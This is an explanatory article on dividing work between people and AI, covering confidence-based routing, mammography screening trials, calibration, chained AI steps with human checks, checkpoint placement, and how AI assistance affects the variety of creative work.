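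The AI did better without people even when it was only moderately confident. It decided alone whenever it rated a statement at least 69% likely to be true or at least 67% likely to be false. Those thresholds suit amateurs checking trivia, where every error counts equally, but would be much too low for checking moles.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, it got 86.4% of statements right. The best routing would send 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. Showing people every estimate and letting them decide would lower it to 83%. For every 1,000 statements, the best routing would have people make about 139 checks to get three or four more right. Of 20 apparent model errors the researchers examined, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so people may add even less than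 estimated.

### Should people choose which cases to hand over?

In that experiment, a fixed threshold determined which statements people saw. But an office worker with an AI assistant usually chooses herself what to hand over to it, and people seem to be bad at this.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI sort images into categories, such as breeds of dog. In one arrangement, people could pass images to the AI, and in the other, the AI passed images to people. The AI was better than people on average. People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI passed images to people. They did so even when those people were poor at the task.

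The participants didn't seem to dislike using the AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) report teaching people a simple rule, which was to do an image themselves if they were certain and otherwise hand it to the AI. People followed the rule but improved only slightly, because they couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. This weakness is similar to the fact-checkers' overconfidence. The AI had a usable, though imperfect, measure of its own uncertainty.

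In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) worked out the best way to divide the sorting of 100 images between people and AI. They used data from a separate experiment, in which people sorted the images with or without the AI's advice, and assumed there was enough human time in total for one person to look at each image. The AI would sort the 64 easiest images alone, one person with the AI's advice would sort each of the next 16, and several people without AI would sort each of the 20 hardest.

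In simulations, accuracy under this arrangement was 19.5 percentage points higher than when one unaided person did each image. Fügener and colleagues report smaller gains over the unaided person when the AI did every image (8.9 points) or a person did each one with the AI's advice (11.7 points). Routing also frees people for the hardest cases, but a clinic would lose that benefit if it used the saved time to cut staff.

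### Breast screening in Germany

Breast screening has tested routing on a much larger scale and with far more at stake. In Germany, two radiologists normally read each woman's scans independently. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to call her back for more tests. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists mostly read normal scans.

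*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI software from the company Vara. The software tagged about 59% of these women's scans as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert only if a radiologist judged one of those scans normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The software gave no opinion on the remaining scans.

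The alert is a verifier, like AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya, but it appears only when the AI is confident and the radiologist disagrees. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of the women had cancer. At about one cancer for every 11 alerts, the second look was worthwhile, since it took only a minute or two.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women in both groups.

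However, the study didn't allocate women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags when they chose. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans and readers. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on it. The correction held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would rule out hidden differences between the groups more reliably. Vara's staff also took part in the study.

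More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's scans. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each woman's scans a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%. That leaves about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so most women in the AI group must have had a single reader.

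The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The table gives the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
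|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, the limit the researchers had set in advance. That is a good result even if the AI prevented no interval cancers, because radiologists in the AI group did little more than half as much reading.

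The significant rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Going by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. The next screening might have found many of the other 65 or so anyway, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers were of each kind.

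In both countries, at least one radiologist still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists using AI found among these 154,891 scans, or about one in 7,700. They estimated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and that radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women. Fully automating a step because human review adds little requires this kind of evidence, but these results come from a calculation, and nobody yet knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

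### Can the clinic trust the AI's confidence?

Routing depends on the AI's confidence being *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a 90% probability, it is right 90% of the time. If the AI that sorts moles is right on only 80% of those photographs, letting it sort each one uses an average of 40 minutes, twice as much time as passing the photograph to a doctor. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule does badly when the probabilities are far off.

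A clinic can use past cases to correct the AI's confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. The correction matters most near the threshold above which the AI decides a case. If that threshold is 90%, the AI decides the case whether its confidence should be 96% or 99%.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not work as well as using the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". When Agarwal and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o, its answers were right 67.5% of the time when they asked and 73.3% when they used the probabilities. The confidence levels it stated also often seemed to be rounded, which makes it harder to set a precise threshold.

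Calibration can also go out of date, for example if patients buy phones with different cameras or the supplier updates the model. During the German study, Vara updated its AI models three times. The doctors may change as well. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method for routing cases among several experts doesn't account for changes in their behavior.

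Routing can hide such changes, because doctors give an opinion only on the cases passed to them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that have to learn from feedback that is partial in this way and also delayed. If the AI becomes confidently wrong about one type of mole, no doctor will see those photographs. The clinic can guard against this by also sending doctors a small random sample of the cases the AI is confident about.

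### What happens when people get only the hard cases?

If the AI takes the easy cases, the cases left for people take longer on average. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the normal-tagged scans would therefore have cut the AI group's scans by 59% but its reading time by only about 46%. A manager who cut radiologists' hours by 59% would leave them too little time for the remaining scans.

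A backlog also makes patients wait longer when the AI refers their cases to a doctor. If the delay counts as an extra 20 minutes for each referred mole, Chow's rule lowers the confidence the AI needs to decide a case itself from 90% to 80%. The AI then decides more of its doubtful cases just when doctors are too busy to notice its mistakes. It would be safer to keep the minimum confidence fixed and bring in more doctors when the queue grows.

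Doctors will also make more mistakes on hard cases than they do on average. The 5% error rate in the mole example covers all photographs. If doctors get 20% of the hard ones wrong, passing a case to them loses an average of 50 minutes instead of 20, and the AI should decide whenever it is more than 75% sure. So before setting a threshold, the clinic should measure its doctors' error rate on the kind of cases they will receive.

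Seeing mostly hard cases may also change how people work. Without the normal-tagged scans, cancer would have been more than twice as common among the scans that German radiologists read. That might keep them more alert, since people easily miss things they rarely see. But they would also have fewer ordinary scans for comparison, and trainees would have few easy ones to learn from. The clinic's doctors would still see some ordinary photographs, because checking the AI requires a random sample of the cases where it is confident.

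## How do the choices for single steps combine in a whole workflow?

Even if every step is divided sensibly, the whole workflow may gain little, because the improved steps may be a small part of it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where one operator ran a dipping machine for circuit boards, soldered motor cables by hand and inspected finished motors. A robot took over the soldering, which had used 163 of the operator's 319 seconds per motor, so that stage could handle 81% to 99% more motors. But a motor takes about 3,200 seconds to make in total, and the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%. If another stage was already the bottleneck, the factory would finish no more motors than before.

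The right role for the AI in one step also depends on the steps just before and after it, so a role that looks wasteful for that step alone can still be the best choice.

### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a workflow as a fixed sequence of steps that must all succeed. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and a person verifies the output. The paper calls the second option an "augmented" step, which corresponds to an accelerator. In an AI chain, the AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last output. If that output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again.

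The expected human time for a chain is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the last output once, and each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right.

The paper's main example has three unnamed steps and gives their times without units. Suppose the steps produce a publisher's sales report and the times are in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
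|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the sales figures | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choosing rival titles for comparison | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Writing the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the publisher decides each step separately, an analyst collects the figures and chooses the titles, and the AI writes the summary. The whole workflow then takes 35.4 minutes.

If the AI does all three steps and the analyst checks only the summary, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. She needs about 3.9 attempts on average, at 4 minutes each, for a total of 15.6 minutes. That is less than half the time, even though she is better than the AI at two of the three steps.

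Most of the saving comes from the sales figures. The AI collects them reliably, but checking them separately takes as long as collecting them, so the AI saves time on this step only if nobody checks it separately. The chain includes the choice of titles because it comes between two steps the AI does well. If the analyst still collected the figures herself, handing over the choice of titles would be a mistake, since chaining it with the summary would bring the total to 39.8 minutes.

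An improvement in AI can therefore make little difference until it makes a chain worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues show this with a workflow of only the last two steps. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 85% to 90% on the summary and from 17% to 31% on the titles. By their formula, the total time falls by only 0.3 minutes, because the analyst still chooses the titles. If the rates then rise to 95% and 57%, chaining the steps becomes worthwhile, and the total time falls by another 3 minutes.

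### The order of the steps

Whether to use AI at all can depend on the order of the steps. In another example from the paper, two steps are easy for the AI and two are hard. Each easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Each hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time.

If easy and hard steps alternate, a person should do all four, which takes 28 minutes, because using AI for a single easy step takes an expected 8.6 minutes, compared with 8 by hand. If the two easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both. Together they take an expected 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2 minutes.

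Some workflows allow this kind of reordering. For a new book, the AI might draft the blurb, an editor might phone the author, the AI might turn the blurb into a shop listing, and the editor might phone the printer. If neither call affects the text, the editor can make both calls after the AI has finished both texts, and check the blurb and the listing together. A doctor can't postpone an examination until after the diagnosis, because the diagnosis depends on it.

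Demirer and colleagues also propose a *fragmentation index*, which estimates a workflow's total time without a search for the best arrangement. If every check takes the same time, and no step takes less time by hand than a check does, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighbouring steps' success rates. The higher this sum, the lower the index. In the four-step example, ignoring the differences in checking time, the sum is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when the easy steps come first. The index is a rough guide, since it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25 times the true minimum.

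### Do people use AI for neighbouring steps?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of tasks in 872 US occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The lists don't give the tasks in order, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a language model, put them in the most reasonable order. They also used 525 groups of business activities whose order practitioners had documented.

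AI tasks clustered in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. These runs were short, but longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. After adjustment for the type of occupation or task, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if the one immediately before or after it was. Tasks two places away made no clear difference, though they should have if the clustering arose only because some occupations used AI for everything.

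The model also predicts that people will use less AI when the steps that suit it are scattered through a workflow. The business processes showed this pattern, but the occupations showed no clear effect. The researchers attribute the difference to task order, which is documented for the business processes but inferred for the occupations. However, the AI labels for the business processes are weaker, because each step took its label from the most similar occupational task and many steps had no good match. As a result, only 4% of steps counted as AI steps, compared with 13% in the occupations.

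Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations. Neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other, so an AI that suits one suits the next whether or not anyone chains them. The data also don't show which results people checked. Chaining tasks is worthwhile because it saves checking time, but someone who uses Claude for three tasks in a row may still check each result and save none.

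*Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 startups, offers stronger evidence that it helps to look at the whole workflow. Researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Revenue gains were largest among the most successful firms, so a typical startup may have gained much less. The experiment didn't test chains specifically, and some of the benefit may have come from using AI in more places rather than from arranging the work better.

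### When the final check misses errors

The chain formula assumes that the final check finds every failure. In the sales report, the analyst would have to catch any mistake in the figures during a four-minute check of the summary, although checking the figures directly takes 25 minutes. She might catch a mistake that made the summary absurd, but probably not one that made sales look 8% lower than they were.

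Demirer and colleagues don't calculate what an imperfect check would do to their example. The extension below does so, using a general formula from Zhao, Guo and colleagues' *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is right and *m* the share of wrong results that the check misses. Suppose the analyst never rejects a correct result, makes no mistakes in the steps she does by hand, and has the AI try again until she accepts something. She accepts an attempt with probability

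*a* = *q* + *m*(1 − *q*).

The expected time is then *t*/*a*, and the share of accepted results that are wrong is *m*(1 − *q*)/*a*.

Suppose the check misses 10% of wrong results. Of 100 attempts at the whole chain, about 26 are right and 74 are wrong. The analyst accepts the 26 and about 7 of the wrong ones, so 22% of the reports she accepts are wrong. If the AI writes only the summary, 90 of 100 attempts are right and she accepts one of the 10 wrong ones, so about 1% of the accepted reports are wrong.

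| Wrong results the check misses | Chain: minutes | Chain: accepted reports that are wrong | AI for summary only: minutes | AI for summary only: accepted reports that are wrong | Loss per wrong report at which the two break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 0% | 35.4 | 0% | Chain always better |
| 2% | 14.7 | 5.5% | 35.4 | 0.2% | 394 minutes |
| 10% | 12.1 | 22% | 35.4 | 1.1% | 109 minutes |
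| 30% | 8.3 | 47% | 35.3 | 3.2% | 62 minutes |

We can find the break-even point by adding each arrangement's expected loss to its time. With a 10% miss rate and a loss of *L* minutes per wrong report, the chain's total is 12.1 + 0.225*L* minutes, and the other arrangement's is 35.4 + 0.011*L* minutes. These are equal when *L* is about 109 minutes, so the chain is a bad choice if a wrong report would lead the publisher to print 5,000 copies too many.

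A worse check makes the chain look faster, because the analyst accepts wrong reports instead of asking for another attempt. A publisher that measured only time would conclude that careless checking had improved the workflow. A miss rate of 10% may also be too low, since Anthropic's testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But if the AI chose the wrong rival titles because it doesn't know the market, it may choose them again. In the worst case, it gets 26% of reports right at the first attempt and never succeeds with the rest. Even with a perfect check, the analyst would then have to use the 35.4-minute method for the other 74%, and the average would be about 30 minutes instead of 15.6. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the error rate varied sharply between points in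 a chain, so a single rate didn't fit the data.

Most of the chain's failures come from the choice of titles, which the analyst can make herself in 6 minutes. She could let the AI collect the figures, then choose the titles herself, then let the AI write the summary, and check only the summary. If she repeats the whole process whenever she rejects a report, this takes about 11.5 minutes with a 10% miss rate, plus the time to instruct the AI to collect the figures, and 1.7% of the accepted reports would be wrong. Demirer and colleagues' model excludes this arrangement because it requires a check whenever work passes from the AI to a person. That requirement makes sense if the analyst has to study the figures closely before she can choose the titles, but it rules out the best arrangement if she only needs to know which book the report is about.

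### Where to put checkpoints

The chain formula tends to give very long chains because it counts only the person's time. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time and all checks take equally long, the formula gives about 20 steps per check, but only 36% of chains of that length would succeed. If the check misses 10% of wrong results, about 15% of the accepted results would be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues' formula for spacing checks also counts the AI's work. Suppose a workflow has *n* steps, the AI gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, and a perfect check costs as much as *c* steps. If someone checks after every *k* steps and the AI redoes any stretch that fails, the expected cost is

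(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) / (1 − *ε*)^*k*.

If each step has an error rate *ε* of 4.9% and a check takes as much work as four steps (*c* = 4), a 16-step workflow takes 84 steps' worth of work with a check after every step, 36 with a check after every eight, and 45 with a single check at the end. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is about √(*c*/*ε*) steps, so checks that take four times as much work should be twice as far apart. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems, the formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would take the least work for three different values of *c*. A program did the checking in these tests and made no mistakes, but a person might make some.

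People can also save time by checking the AI's work partway through. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated AI agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. When the software asked them to check at calculated points, a task took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Checking partway cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. It makes sense to put more checks near the start, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The experiment didn't compare the calculated points with a simple rule such as checking halfway, so the calculation may add little.

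Spacing formulas also treat every step alike, but a check belongs before any action that can't be undone, wherever that action falls in the sequence. The chain formula assumes that the analyst can throw away a failed attempt and start again, but if the AI emails the report to 200 bookshops halfway through the chain, she can't take it back. The 12 design rules in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) include a similar safeguard that requires an AI workflow to evaluate raw outside input, such as a user's post, before it triggers any change. Zhou and colleagues' model minimises time and doesn't account for harm, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions as future work.

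A check is also valuable *where later steps would hide an error*. If an AI summarises a patient's file and leaves out an allergy, the referral letter it writes from the summary may still read well. A reader of the letter would have no reason to suspect an omission, so someone has to compare the summary with the file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were sparse but severe, and easy to overlook. Newer models may do better, but anyone who reads only the latest edit will still miss damage elsewhere in the document.

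A check that takes little time or money can be worthwhile even if errors are rare. A program can confirm in a second that the AI has figures for all 40 bookshops and that they add up to the stated total. If the budget doesn't cover a check after every step, the publisher can find out which steps need one most. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running AI workflows, does this by inserting faults to find the most vulnerable steps, then choosing a check for each that balances accuracy against cost. To save time, it also starts the next step while the check is running and goes back if the check fails. This is safe only if the next step can be undone.

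The sales figures are a harder case, because errors in them stay hidden and a full check takes 25 minutes. The analyst could check the figures for five of the 40 shops against the original records. Like the sampling audits of prescription renewals, this would probably reveal an error repeated across shops, such as counting returned books as sold, but would probably miss an isolated one.

### The value of the remaining human work

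Automating some steps also changes how much a person can contribute to the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The quality of the result is the product of the tasks' qualities, so one bad task can ruin good work on the rest. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

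In an invented example, an editor has six hours for three tasks. One hour brings a task to 50% of perfect quality, and each further hour halves the remaining shortfall. If she spends two hours on each task, all three reach 75%, and the overall quality is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. If an AI takes over one task and also reaches 75%, she can spend three hours on each of the other two, which brings them to 87.5%. The overall quality rises to 57%, even though the AI does its task no better than she did. An AI that reached only 60% would still raise the overall quality from 42% to 46%.

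Handing a second task to an AI that reaches 75% would lower overall quality slightly, to 55%. The editor would have six hours for the last task, but the extra time would not improve it enough to make up for the lower quality of the task she gave up. So the benefit of automating one task depends on which others the AI already does. Gans and Goldfarb also show that automating several tasks at once can be best, even if the machines improve only gradually.

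Better automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. If the AI's quality on its one task rises from 60% to 90%, any improvement the editor makes in her own tasks adds 50% more to the overall result than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of their work, and that forecasts that average the risk to each task will overstate how many workers AI displaces. But the overall result improves only if the editor keeps her hours. If her employer cut her to four hours when the AI took over one task at 75% quality, she would still have two hours for each of the others, and the overall quality would stay at 42%.

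Tasks can also be linked through what people learn from doing them, as when writing a note helps a doctor notice that a diagnosis is wrong. *Workflows and Automation* argues that automating the first few of these linked tasks may add little or no output, because workers go on doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that machines can't do. Automating the rest adds more, because it then becomes efficient to use the automation fully. A clinic that tries AI only on its notes might therefore see almost no gain, even if automating the notes, letters and billing codes together would save a lot of time.

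## How should creative work be divided?

Creative work differs from safety-critical work because success is partly a matter of taste, a bad draft can usually be thrown away with little loss, variety is valuable in itself, and people may value the process of making the work. Each difference affects which role suits the AI.

Creative work depends on taste, so the person whose taste counts has to see it before it goes out. For example, an AI can export cover files unattended, but it shouldn't choose the cover unless the art director would be happy with any of the options.

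Having the AI offer options suits work where failures matter little. An art director who rejects seven covers out of eight loses only a few minutes, but a doctor who had to reject seven prescriptions out of eight would stop using the software.

Variety makes a set of options more useful. In the earlier invented example, where the art director likes one cover in five, she had an 83% chance of liking at least one of eight independent proposals. If the eight were four versions each of two concepts, and she liked either all the versions of a concept or none, her chance would be 36%. Variety also matters between publishers, since readers may not notice a crime novel whose cover looks like all the others in the shop.

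When someone values making the work as well as having it, the AI's speed may not matter. A novelist who loves writing dialogue and hates writing synopses can reasonably give the AI only the synopses, even if it is better at dialogue.

Some steps in a creative project still need as much caution as safety-critical work. A false health claim in an advertisement can harm people, so the advertisement needs a factual check however good it looks.

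### Better stories that are more alike

People and AI together may do slightly better at creative work than either alone, but average quality doesn't show how similar the results are. Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured both in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. About a third worked alone, a third could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

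Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication). The writers who did worst on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who did best gained almost nothing.

The AI-aided stories were also more alike. The increase in similarity was noticeable but modest, equal to about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. All requests for ideas on the same topic used the same one-sentence prompt, which probably added to the similarity. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

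*Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) tested which division of the work causes the sameness. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

| Who did what | Average similarity between stories |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 0.65 |
| Students planned, AI wrote | 0.71 |
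| Students and AI shared every stage | 0.74 |
| AI did everything, students accepted or rejected it | 0.78 |

Readers rated the stories in the last group about a third of a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those in the other two AI groups. Students took 36% less time on average with AI, though practice from the first day may have helped. Total time didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements. Letting the AI do the planning therefore made the stories worse and more alike without clearly saving time. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and the difference in quality may be smaller with current models.

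*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. The captions became more alike when AI generated the ideas, but not when people generated the ideas and AI helped choose among them.

Both studies suggest that people should supply the ideas. But Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, found that who writes the final version affects variety more than who supplies the ideas. Their participants worked on very short stories, or on hypotheses about strange events such as stars vanishing one by one. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than those from people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas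 and the AI did the writing, variety was lower for both tasks.

These results are partly compatible, because Hosanagar and Ahn didn't test AI ideas with human writing. The conflict with the caption experiment is harder to explain. Nguyen and colleagues let people ask for new ideas at any time, which may have helped them avoid obvious ones. Until someone compares the arrangements on the same task, the cautious choice is for people to produce both the first ideas and the final version, with the AI drafting in between. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that combination.

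### Ghostwriters and sounding boards

An AI can also comment on a person's draft instead of writing one. *Large language model in creative work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared these roles by having experts and non-experts write advertisements, then measuring how often people on social media clicked on them. The AI either wrote the text as a "ghostwriter" or gave feedback on what the person had written as a "sounding board".

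The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that the experts stayed too close to the AI's version. Non-experts who used the sounding board wrote advertisements closer in content to the experts'. A sounding board is like a verifier, but it comments on quality as well as mistakes.

Today's models may write better advertisements than many experts, but someone who already has a good idea still has more to lose by starting with the AI's idea. This fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that the most creative writers gained almost nothing from AI ideas.

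AI can also help with everyday creative work. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that randomly gave ChatGPT to some of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm for a working week. According to Freeman News, from Tulane University's business school, those given ChatGPT produced more novel and practical ideas, but some benefited much more than others.

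AI may save little time when people care about the result. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), writers who could earn a reward for originality or technical quality spent 18.6 minutes on a piece with AI and 20.6 without it. Reading and revising the AI's suggestions probably used up much of the time it saved.

### Do newer models or different prompts help?

Newer models don't seem to produce more varied work by themselves. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were, with zero as the closest possible match. For lists of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest.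 For 100 real open-ended requests, which are closer to ordinary use, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

Part of the fall could come from newer models laying out their lists in similar ways, rather than from the ideas in them. Patel and colleagues compared each list of uses as a single text and didn't control for length.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise a broader objection to such measurements. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and vocabulary, so software can rate them as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity threshold that an influential 2025 paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some extra similarity after allowing for this effect. Their objection also doesn't explain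 a fall over time, because Patel and colleagues used the same prompts for old and new models.

Better prompts can make each idea more novel but still leave the ideas similar to one another. *IDEAFix* (2026) found this when it tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. Ideas from every model still leaned heavily towards digital technology.

Giving different users different AIs seems to help more. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by adding 300 plots from ten AI personas. It attributes the loss of variety to everyone using the same set-up rather than to AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues also got more varied work in most arrangements when the AI drew on five models and many personas instead of one model.

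A single user can ask for ideas one at a time and tell the AI to make each one different. In a study of ideas for reusing waste, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, people told the AI after each answer to tackle a different problem with a different solution. Its ideas then scored about as high for novelty as those of a human crowd. An art director could ask for her eight covers in the same way, and give each of her designers a different model or set of reference pictures.

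The variety of a whole collection also depends on how many of its makers use AI. Let *x* be the share who do. Nguyen and colleagues show that the average difference between two works picked at random is

(1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*,

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided works, *A* between two AI-aided works, and *M* between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.60, *A* is 0.50 and *M* is 0.65 (invented figures). If everyone uses AI, the average difference falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If half do, it stays at 0.60, and if a quarter do, it rises slightly to 0.61, because AI-aided works differ more from unaided ones than unaided ones differ from each other.

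This may help explain a result in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), which followed stories through many rounds in networks of people, AIs or both. The AI-only stories began as the most varied but grew more alike, and the mixed network ended with the most variety. People's stories can also grow more alike without AI. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), human stories lost variety over two rounds of review and revision, though they began far more varied than the AI's.

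### Creativity after the AI is gone

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week. Half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five of the seven days and did better than the others on those days. On the last day, when nobody had ChatGPT, the two groups did about equally well.

However, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike a month later, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 among the rest, although the groups had started out almost equally similar. Each group had about 30 people, so this result needs to be replicated.

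*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In one, people thought of unusual uses for objects. Some had no help, some received seven ideas from an AI, and some received seven strategies from an AI for coming up with their own ideas. After a one-minute break, everyone did another round without help. In that round, people who had received strategies were less original than those who had received no help, and their ideas were more alike. Those who had received ready-made ideas showed no clear loss of originality.

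In the other experiment, people looked for a word that linked three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who received hints from the AI later did worse unaided than those who received nothing. Coaching from an AI is therefore not necessarily better for people's skills than answers from one. But a few minutes of coaching by software is a poor guide to the effects of years of use, and a good teacher would adapt the advice to the student.

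### When should people have ideas before seeing the AI's?

An early suggestion from AI can help or hinder design work. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one, by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people who used AI images fixated more on the examples they saw and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. In the other, by Hou and colleagues, AI reduced people's fixation and improved their work. A finished picture may be harder to put out of mind than a rough suggestion, but neither experiment establishes this.

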